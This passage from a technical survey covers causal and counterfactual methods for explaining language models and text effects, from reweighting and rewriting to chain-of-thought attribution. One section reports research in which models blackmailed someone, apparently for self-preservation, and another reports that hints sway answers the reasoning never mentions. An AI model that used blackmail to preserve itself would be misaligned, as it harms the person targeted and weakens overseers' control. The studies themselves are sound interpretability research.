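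Overlap is the condition that $p$ is above 0 and below 1 in every relevant context. Estimating the effect on the treated requires only that $p$ be below 1. All texts with the token get the same weight, so the lone complaint with the token counts no more than any one review. Texts without the token get a weight proportional to $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for the reviews and about 0.01 for the complaints. These weights become very large only in contexts where the token is almost always present, since $p=0.99$ gives a factor of 99.

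### When the text determines the property

Almost every context is unique, so analysts can't estimate $p$ by counting and instead train a classifier to predict the token or property from a description of the text. A fuller description leaves out fewer confounders, but a description of the entire text includes the property itself. For example, if the full wording of a complaint is known, the complaint is either polite or not, so $p$ is 0 or 1 and overlap fails everywhere.

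Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that this violation of overlap is often only apparent. They divide a text into a part shaped only by the property (for politeness, words such as "please" and "thank you"), a part shaped only by other factors (such as the product being discussed), and a part shaped by both. Removing confounding requires only the last two parts. Those two parts may not show for certain whether the text was polite, so leaving out the first part can restore overlap.

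Nobody knows which words belong to which part, so Gui and Veitch replace the text $X$ with two numbers. A neural network predicts the outcome for the text if it is polite, $Q(1,X)$, and if it is not, $Q(0,X)$. Suppose it gives a complaint a 50 percent chance of a prompt reply if polite and 30 percent if rude. The analyst compares this complaint with others that have the same pair of predictions, however different their wording. With $A=1$ for polite texts and $\eta(X)$ for the pair of predictions, the estimand is

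$$\mathbb{E}_{X\mid A=1}\Big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \eta(X),A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \eta(X),A=0]\Big].$$

This is an average over polite texts, so it is an effect on the treated. It also holds fixed the wording that depends jointly on politeness and other factors, so it leaves out any effect politeness has through that wording. Genuine violations remain a problem. If nobody complains rudely about some product, the network's prediction for a rude complaint about it is an extrapolation.

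Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The property was whether a review gave five stars or one or two, and they generated the outcome so that the true effect was known to be 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average error was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for an estimator that uses only the network's predictions. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57 to 87 percent of the repetitions, while the other estimator's intervals almost never did. Overlap was easy to achieve here because the only confounder was whether the product was a CD, and both CDs and other products had plenty of good and bad reviews.

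They also applied the method to consumer complaints about financial companies. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by an estimated 20 points (interval 17 to 23). The reversal is plausible, but it assumes that the text contains every common cause of politeness and response time. For example, a slow company could both provoke rude complaints and answer late, so the text would have to reveal which company it was. Given the test results, the interval probably also understates the uncertainty.

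### Isolated and natural effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects that a property of a text can have on its readers. The natural effect compares texts with and without the property as they occur, along with everything that usually accompanies it. Humorous film scripts, for example, also tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humor includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect requires the rest of the text, $c$, to follow one target distribution $P^*$ on both sides:

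$$\tau^*=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P^*}\big[Y(1,c)-Y(0,c)\big].$$

In the invented example of "superb" in reviews, the natural effect is 0.40 and the isolated effect is 0.10. If readers receive texts at random, the natural effect is also causal, but it is the effect of the kind of text as a whole rather than of the word alone. A producer choosing between finished scripts may want the natural effect, while a writer considering adding a joke to one script needs the isolated effect.

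The ATE and ATT target distributions give the two sets of weights described above. For any other target, the weight is $1/p$ or $1/(1-p)$ times $P^*(c)/P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the frequency of the context in the corpus. An isolated effect, like the average effect of "bad", can change with the target distribution if the property interacts with the rest of the text.

The estimator combines weights with a model $\hat g$ that predicts the outcome:

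$$\hat\tau=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\hat g(1,c_j)-\hat g(0,c_j)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\gamma_i\big(Y_i-\hat g(a_i,c_i)\big).$$

The first sum is the average predicted effect over $m$ texts from the target distribution. The second sum corrects it using the model's errors on $n$ observed texts, where $a_i$ is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for texts without it, and $\hat\gamma_i$ is the estimated weight, which is negative for texts without the property. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 0.15 for "superb" but the true effect is 0.10. If the weights are correct, the weighted errors average −0.05 and correct the estimate to 0.10. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the weighted errors average zero and don't bias the estimate. The estimator is therefore doubly robust, meaning it is unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct.

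All this assumes that the text contains every confounder. Lin and colleagues note that many labeled datasets satisfy this assumption because annotators receive texts at random. Logs of a fixed language model also satisfy it if they contain the full input, since the output then depends only on that input and random sampling.

### How much of the text to describe

The analyst can't use the full rest of the text in either the model or the weights, so has to choose a shorter description of it. Lin and colleagues measure the quality of this description by its fidelity, $\sigma^2$, which is the mean squared error of the predicted outcomes, and its overlap, $\nu^2$, which is the mean squared weight. Lower values are better for both. If the token has a probability of 0.5 in every context, $\nu^2$ is 4, and if that probability is 0.01, $\nu^2$ is 101.

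A description of the text that omits less usually gives worse overlap. A detailed description, such as the vector a language model computes for the text, helps to predict the outcome, but it also helps to predict whether the property is present, which pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1. A list of word categories gives better overlap but omits more. Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice because every description is incomplete, but the same incompleteness can leave confounders uncontrolled.

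They limit the resulting bias with a bound. If $\tau_s$ is the effect computed with the shorter description, then

$$|\tau_s-\tau^*|\;\le\;\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D,$$

where the analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to represent how much the omitted information could explain about the outcome and the weights. Dividing the size of the effect by $\sigma\nu$ gives a robustness value, the largest product $C_YC_D$ at which the sign of the effect is still safe. For an effect of 0.10 with $\sigma=0.2$, the robustness value is 0.25 if $\nu^2=4$ but only 0.05 if $\nu^2=101$. Rare tokens thus make an estimate more vulnerable to omitted information as well as noisier.

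Lin and colleagues tested the estimator on Amazon reviews with an artificial count of "helpful" votes, generated from ten categories of words, such as internet slang. They estimated the effect of one category at a time. As they increased the number of other categories in the description from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects. Fidelity and the robustness value increased, but overlap worsened. This was a best case because the description with all nine categories omitted nothing that affected the outcome.

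A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide and semaglutide. Earlier researchers had extracted from each post which drug the writer took and whether they lost more than 5 percent of their weight. A clinical trial provided the true effect for comparison. Lin and colleagues tried many ways of representing the posts, including word lists, vectors from language models and a language model's answers to questions about the writer. Almost all the estimates favored tirzepatide, consistent with the trial, but every confidence interval included zero. The vectors from one model, MPNet, had very poor overlap, and compressing them to 200 numbers improved both the overlap and the estimate.

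The description whose estimate came closest to the trial result also had one of the two highest robustness values. Its estimate would stay positive even if as much information were lost as when the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" are hidden. However, robustness to omitted information doesn't remove sampling error, which alone leaves the sign of the effect uncertain. The trial's patients had type 2 diabetes, so the true effect among the Reddit users may also differ from the trial result.

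### Having a language model write the other version

An analyst can have a language model write comparable texts instead of searching for them. The method in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounding concepts that must stay the same, and it can also name concepts that may change as a result. For example, a prompt to make the service positive changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter".

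The alternative, called matching, is to find an existing review that praises the service and is otherwise similar to the original. Gat and colleagues report that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, but the match may be a review like "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", which differs from the original in many other ways.

The wording of the rewrite instruction defines the property being changed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites. A vague instruction is another treatment with multiple versions.

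Even with a clear instruction, a rewrite often changes more than the analyst requested. Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to give better ones. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the responses, and it nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they requested. One film review began with "It" and was full of typos. When they asked for a version that didn't start with a vowel, GPT-4o also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points.

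### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method Reber and colleagues propose, has the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property. It then compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original. For a text $y$ that has the property, the effect is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the property present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$). The second rewrite of the film review started with "It" again, kept the corrected spelling and scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is then zero, as it should be.

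Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the unrequested changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so the language model can't fix more typos when making a text positive than when making it negative. Second, the reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the property and everything rewriting leaves alone, and another that depends on the features rewriting changes by accident. Sentiment and typos therefore can't interact in their effect on the reward.

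If only the second assumption fails, RATE still estimates an average effect, but over different contexts from the originals. Suppose politeness adds 1.0 to the reward of a well-spelled response and 0.2 if the response is full of typos. If half of the originals are full of typos, the average effect in the originals is 0.6. Both versions in a double rewrite are well spelled, so RATE would give 1.0, which is the effect of politeness in the language model's own style of writing.

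In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the plain comparison and the single rewrite estimated a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another, they measured how length affected a sentiment classifier as long reviews became more likely to be positive. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, and the single rewrite's changed only a little. Neither experiment included a strong interaction between the property and the accidental changes, so neither tested the assumption most likely to fail.

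For several leading reward models of the time, plain comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also examined a model whose developers had tried to reduce this preference. By RATE's estimates, it had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalize complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

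### Counterfactuals written by people

To check such methods, researchers need texts for which the effect is already known. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving the rest as it was. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, so researchers can use the data to measure the effect of an edit on readers as well as on a model.

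These are the average effects, in stars, of changing one aspect from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Effect on readers' ratings | Effect on a BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns rank the effects in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues describe them as well aligned. Using the BERT classifier in place of human readers gave a nearly correct effect for food, but overstated the effect of service by 45 percent and that of ambiance by 37 percent.

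They then tested explanation methods by comparing each method's estimate for a single edit with the actual change in the model's output. A simple baseline did best overall. It takes the model's output for another review with the desired ratings for all four aspects and subtracts the output for the original review. Only two of the more elaborate methods matched it on any measure. ConceptSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did worse, but it had no information about which change the editor made.

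The edited reviews can also serve as training data. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains explanation methods on 19,684 pairs of human-edited texts and, separately, on 74,574 pairs of existing reviews with the desired aspects.

Gat and colleagues later found that language models could do much better than the simple baseline. They averaged the error over five models and three measures of distance. The error was 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits, 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples in its prompt, 0.52 for a matching method they trained for the purpose, and 0.58 for the simple baseline. Choosing a random review with the desired value of the edited aspect gave 0.66, so most matching methods were only slightly better than chance.

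### Counterfactuals from a known process

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking. They built the process that generates the texts instead of asking people to edit them. Their three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The texts in each dataset average a little over 300 words.

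In each dataset, equations and random noise determine the values of at least eight concepts. In the job applications, for instance, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a made-up persona and a template based on real writing. To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. They turn off random sampling so that chance doesn't add differences.

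The table compares results on CEBaB (with a single match) and LIBERTy. The order score is the share of cases in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a class, so guessing would give about 0.5:

| Method | Error, CEBaB | Error, LIBERTy | Order score, LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
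| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a model trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Rewriting was the best of these four methods on CEBaB but the worst on LIBERTy, where its order score is no better than guessing. Matching with a model trained to predict the label was the best on LIBERTy, though it did no better than a random match on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate how people edit short texts, whereas explanations score well on LIBERTy if they reflect how the texts came about.

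The two benchmarks' different estimands may explain part of the difference. A CEBaB editor changes one aspect and leaves the rest alone. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, so the reference effect includes those consequences. The best rewriting prompt allowed such changes, but a language model can't determine how large they should be without the equations that generated the data. Matching methods use texts generated with those equations, so the texts already reflect them.

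The winning matching method's success is also narrower than its average suggests. Its error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, a general language model that received only a prompt. Its advantage nearly disappeared for GPT-4o, where the next best method had an error of 0.52. A model trained to predict the label probably finds good matches for other models trained on the same task because they respond to the same features.

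All the models in LIBERTy date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the methods used double rewriting, so the low score for rewrites may not apply to newer models or to RATE. Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark, on political stances, and found patterns similar to those on CEBaB. But GPT-4 wrote the reference texts for that second benchmark, which probably favors methods that use a similar language model.

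Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to measure how strongly each model reacts to demographic concepts, by summing the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities. They report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 generally reacted less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models did, and attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. For the job applications, GPT-4o's score for race was 0.417, compared with between 0.522 and 0.742 for the fine-tuned models. For the interviews about workplace violence, however, GPT-4o had the highest score for race of all five models, 0.724.

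## What changes when the output is itself a sequence of tokens?

Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so a prompt token can affect a later output token both directly and by changing the tokens in between. The total effect includes both routes. The direct effect is what remains when the analyst holds the tokens in between fixed.

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes some reasoning, which either favors B or doesn't, and then answers. These are invented numbers:

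| | Share of reasoning that favors B | Probability of answering B after such reasoning | Probability of answering B after other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The model's probability of answering B is 0.67 with the hint and 0.26 without it, so the total effect is 0.41. The direct effect is 0.05 if the reasoning favors B and 0.15 if it doesn't. An analyst who kept stored reasoning that favors B and removed only the hint would see the probability fall by 0.05, and might conclude that the hint hardly mattered.

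There is more than one way to split the total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the reasoning. If the model received no hint but continued from reasoning it had written with the hint, it would answer B with a probability of 0.58, which makes the indirect part 0.32 and the direct part 0.09. If it received the hint but continued from reasoning it had written without it, the probability would be 0.39, which makes the indirect part 0.28 and the direct part 0.13. The two splits differ because the hint and the reasoning interact.

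### Re-scoring and regenerating

After changing the prompt from $x$ to $x'$, an analyst can either re-score the original response $y$ or have the model generate a new one. Re-scoring gives

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x')=\sum_t\big[\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x',y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before $y_t$. Each term on the right is a direct effect on one token. The sum is the total effect on the log-probability of this exact wording, because the model can produce that wording in only one way. It isn't the total effect on the content of the answer. If the changed prompt leads the model to write "Yes, that's right" instead of "Yes, it is", re-scoring can show a large fall although the answer is the same.

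Regenerating responses measures the total effect on a quantity computed from the new responses, such as the share that answer B. It needs many samples, since even with 100 responses per prompt, the difference between two shares near one half has a standard error of about 0.07. Re-scoring a stored response takes one run per prompt and has no sampling noise. Nguyen treats the two methods as answering different questions, so a test of an explanation for a stored response should re-score that response.

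### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen uses the attribution contract, a list of the choices behind an explanation, to distinguish three settings for models that write from left to right:

| Setting | Output to explain | Eligible for credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and earlier output | Nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt | Earlier output |
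| Span-level | The whole response | Prompt | The response |

In the paper's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." In the local setting, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what comes next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, most of it goes to "black". The span-level setting explains the whole French sentence at once.

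Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from a local explanation that the prompt didn't matter. For example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary might blame the summary's earlier words when a passage in the source document had caused the error.

Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much attribution a model's own tokens receive, testing OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. In the local setting, the model's own tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent, the system prompt (the developer's general instructions) 10 percent, and formatting tokens 36 percent. When Nguyen excluded the model's own tokens from the attribution, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The 29 percent figure probably depends on answer length, since the first output token has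 no earlier output tokens that could receive attribution.

The experiment also shows that two ways of checking an explanation can disagree. Integrated Gradients scores should sum to the total change in output, a property called completeness. But OLMoE's choice of experts can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the scores leave out the resulting jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the summed scores and the change in output was 47 percent of that change. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17 percent.

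The rankings nevertheless did well in perturbation tests. Removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them in a random order for 91 percent of the output tokens, and adding them back in score order worked better for 78 percent. The size of the gap in the completeness check was only weakly related to success in these tests. A failed completeness check therefore doesn't show that a ranking is useless, although a ranking doesn't have to be very good to beat a random order.

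Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the method is incomplete there. It may still do no better than guessing on the tasks they studied.

### Fixing the sampling noise

When a model samples its tokens, two responses generated before and after a change to the input can differ because of the change, chance, or both. Averaging over many responses mostly removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't show what one particular response would have been if the input had been different. Finding that out requires using the same random numbers to sample both responses.

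Reusing the random seed is not enough to keep the same random number at each position in the text, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model has written "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." The analyst changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue from there. With the same seed, the random number originally used to select "My" is now used to select the first token after "purple", and each later token also gets a number that was first used earlier in the text.

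Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each position. They then select the token at position $i$ by the Gumbel-Max rule,

$$\arg\max_t\,\{\log D_{i,t}+U_{i,t}\},$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ and the $U_{i,t}$ are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. The rule selects each token with exactly its probability. For the counterfactual, the analyst keeps the noise $U$ and recomputes $D$ for the changed text. In the illustration, the continuation becomes "It is the color of lavender." The noise belongs to positions, so once the new text is a token longer or shorter than the original, the noise no longer lines up with the words it originally selected.

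The Gumbel-Max rule is one of many that reproduce the model's probabilities. Suppose that an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities of three tokens:

| Token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "green" | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "red" | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Another sampler could divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens, in the order of the table, and draw a number from that range. A draw of 0.60 selects "green" before the edit and "red" after it, because the stretch for "red" now begins at 0.55. A Gumbel-Max sampler that selected "green" before the edit would always select it again, because no other token's probability rose by a larger factor. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

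Both samplers have the same probabilities before and after the edit, so no number of outputs can show which counterfactual is right. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) states that, in general, two causal models can agree on the distribution of the observed data and still disagree on a counterfactual. An analyst who runs the model can choose the sampler, which then determines the counterfactual. Applying the Gumbel-Max rule to a response from somebody else's service requires assuming that the service samples that way.

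If the sampling noise wasn't stored, an analyst can try to infer it from the finished text, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the resulting counterfactual is itself random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points this out and also notes that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the original token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely new text resembles the original.

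Chatzi and colleagues used their method to separate direct and total effects in invented census data. Llama 3 8B generated 114 fictional people, listing their attributes in a fixed order. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, the researchers changed the sex and kept all the other attributes that came before income. To measure the total effect, they let the model regenerate everything after sex. In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The total effect varied more than the direct effect.

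This result depends on the order of the list. Occupation could carry part of the effect because it came before income, but education could not because it came after, even though education affects income in the real world.

### Rewriting the rest of the reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the total effect of single sentences in such a chain of thought. They had a 14-billion-parameter model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from each sentence onward. They then compared the distribution of final answers when the model kept the sentence with the distribution when it wrote one with a different meaning. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge.

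This method replaces a sentence with another that the model might have written at that point. Excluding replacements similar to the original prevents the estimated effect from shrinking the way it does when a masked model restores the original word. But if 95 of the 100 new sentences repeat the original, only five remain for the comparison.

An older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effects under this method, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects under resampling. A calculation can change the answer the model would give if interrupted but have little total effect, because the model would have done the same calculation anyway once it had chosen its plan. These results come from 20 chains of thought on ten math problems.

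The model can also bring back a removed sentence's content later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stopped reappearing. They studied four models in a test scenario that led the models to blackmail somebody, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, and eliminating them barely changed the decision (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003).

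Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. This result follows partly from how the effects were measured, because reasoning that never returns to a plan for blackmail is less likely to end in blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also tested the effect of inserting a sentence, for example one that expresses doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains of thought changed the rate of blackmail very little, but sentences the model itself had produced at that point sometimes reduced it by up to 100 percent. The researchers argue that text the model would not have written is off-distribution and that the model often ignores or corrects it. The model's immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan after 67 percent of its own sentences and after 62 to 65 percent of the others.

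### Keeping the reasoning fixed

Resampling a chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, can take 14,400 partial rewrites. AttriCoT, the method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoids this by keeping the stored text. It divides the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and models the average log-probability per token of response unit $y_t$ as

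$$\sum_{s}\alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)+\gamma_t+u_t.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}(x_s)$ is 1 if prompt unit $x_s$ is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it. $\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$ is defined the same way for earlier response units. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the units' scores, $\gamma_t$ is a constant and $u_t$ is the error.

AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and runs the model on the rest. Each run measures the removed unit's effect on every later unit, so a text of 150 units needs only 150 runs besides the original. A regression then estimates the coefficients, which are direct effects because the later units stay the same even if the model would have written something else without the removed unit.

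Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five datasets of math, science, general knowledge and logic problems. They removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability of the stored text fell. The main comparison was with a second method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks the network's attention to a sentence and measures how the next-token probabilities change later in the text.

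AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by 3 to 19 percent on GSM8K. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The test somewhat favors AttriCoT, because both the test and AttriCoT's scores are based on the fall in log-probability after removal.

Blocking attention is also meant to isolate direct effects, but its results correlate only weakly with those of resampling. Bogdan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the two methods, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this correlation substantial because the methods measure partly different effects.

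AttriCoT's formula has no interaction terms. A variant adds an equal number of runs in which it removes two random units at once. This improved the score in 18 of the 20 combinations, but never by much more than 1 percent. On GSM8K with a Llama model, for example, the score rose from 231.00 to 232.39. The other two combinations, both on a set of harder math problems called MATH500, did slightly worse.

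Interactions could still be large despite these small gains, because the variant tests only 150 of the 11,175 pairs in a 150-unit text and uses the results only to adjust the scores of single units. Suppose a chain of thought states an intermediate result twice. Removing one statement lowers the log-probability of the next step by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. Single removals give each statement a score of 0.1. If the regression includes the joint removal and still matches the full text exactly, each score rises to about 1.03. That is about ten times the effect of removing one statement, while the two scores together are about a third less than the effect of removing both. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations are limited and suggest that other formulas could replace them.

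Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover the indirect influence of the prompt without generating new text. Their method, CAGE, starts with scores for how much each output token depends on every earlier token, which can come from any attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero, scales each output token's incoming scores to sum to 1 and collects them in a matrix $A$. The influence along a path is the product of its scores, and the total influence is the sum over all paths:

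$$A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the second output token gets 0.2 of its influence from prompt token P, 0.3 from prompt token Q and 0.5 from the first output token. If the first output token gets 0.9 of its influence from P and 0.1 from Q, the total influence of P on the second is $0.2+0.5\times0.9=0.65$ and that of Q is 0.35. Counting only the direct scores would rank Q above P.

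The calculation assumes that influence passes proportionally along a path, but this assumption can fail. For example, P might determine only the style of the first output token, while the second depends on the first token's meaning. Setting negative scores to zero also discards evidence that a token made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz justify this step by arguing that negative values can cancel out or make the totals unstable, and they report that omitting it made the explanations worse.

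CAGE was compared with direct scores on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In math problems with irrelevant sentences added, CAGE gave a suitable share of the credit to more of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 percent. It also outperformed direct scores in every test that deleted the top-ranked prompt sentences and measured the probability of the original output. Those tests re-score stored text, so they don't show whether CAGE predicts how a newly generated answer would change.

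### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Macar and colleagues used transplanted reasoning to study hints like the professor's opinion in the first example. They selected 40 questions on which such a hint raised the rate of the suggested wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one chain of thought that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the opening sentences of that chain of thought, without the hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times.

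The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They conclude that a hint slightly influences many small decisions in the reasoning. The way they selected examples probably exaggerates this influence, since reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also make that answer more likely. A random sample of the reasoning written with the hint would give a fairer estimate of the indirect effect.

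In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) looked for the direct effects of a similar hint. They asked two models to judge whether a story's author was in the wrong, with or without a note saying that the user thought so. The note lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for a DeepSeek model. Among 500 responses to prompts with the note, they found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned it.

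They then kept each response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. To find where the differences came from, they trained a small module to edit the network's internal state so that one prompt produced the other's probabilities, and scored the edit at each token. High scores often fell on whitespace, punctuation and words from the question. In Gemma, 29.5 percent of the four-space indents had scores in the top 5 percent. In DeepSeek, words from the question such as "wrong" and "author" stood out more.

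These scores measure the effect of editing the internal state at a token's position, not the token itself. A high score for an indent suggests that the internal state there carries information about the note. Deleting the indent might still leave the answer unchanged.

Im and colleagues tested this by copying the original network's internal states at the question and filler positions from one prompt to the other. This reproduced only 16.2 percent of the difference in next-token probabilities for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, though copying the states at randomly chosen positions reproduced much less.

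## Do interventions inside the network avoid the problem?

Interventions inside a language model remove the need to write an altered text, but interactions remain a problem because the parts of the network also depend on one another. The analyst still has to choose a replacement and a context, and can miss parts that duplicate each other.

Intervening inside the network is still attractive. A review can express praise through "superb", "excellent" and "loved", so masking one of these words changes little. If the analyst could remove praise from the network's internal state, all three words would lose their influence. Internal states also have no grammar, so changing a Spanish noun's gender there can't produce an ungrammatical sentence.

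The founding studies date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards, so their numerical results are out of date. Researchers still use most of their methods.

### Removing a concept by training

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, trains a second copy of BERT that no longer represents a chosen concept. Suppose the analyst wants to know how adjectives affect the sentiment score of news articles about politicians. The method attaches two small classifiers to BERT. One guesses from BERT's vectors whether a masked word is an adjective, and the other guesses the political orientation of the politician in the article. BERT then continues its usual training, but with two extra terms in the quantity that it minimizes:

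$$L_{\text{usual}}+L_{\text{politician}}-\lambda L_{\text{adjective}}.$$

Each $L$ is an error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term. Because of the minus sign, BERT learns to make adjectives harder to detect, while the adjective classifier keeps learning to detect them. The politician term keeps BERT from also losing information about politicians, which correlates with the adjectives.

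The analyst then compares the sentiment predictions based on the original BERT with those from the altered one. For each text, the effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6.

The paper's definition averages the predictions before taking absolute values, so effects with opposite signs cancel. Its estimator takes absolute values for each text before averaging, as the mean absolute change does, so these effects don't cancel.

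Removing a concept solves the problem of redundant words that express the same concept, but not the problem of interactions between concepts. If adjectives matter more in articles about one politician than in articles about another, the average effect of adjectives still depends on how often each politician appears.

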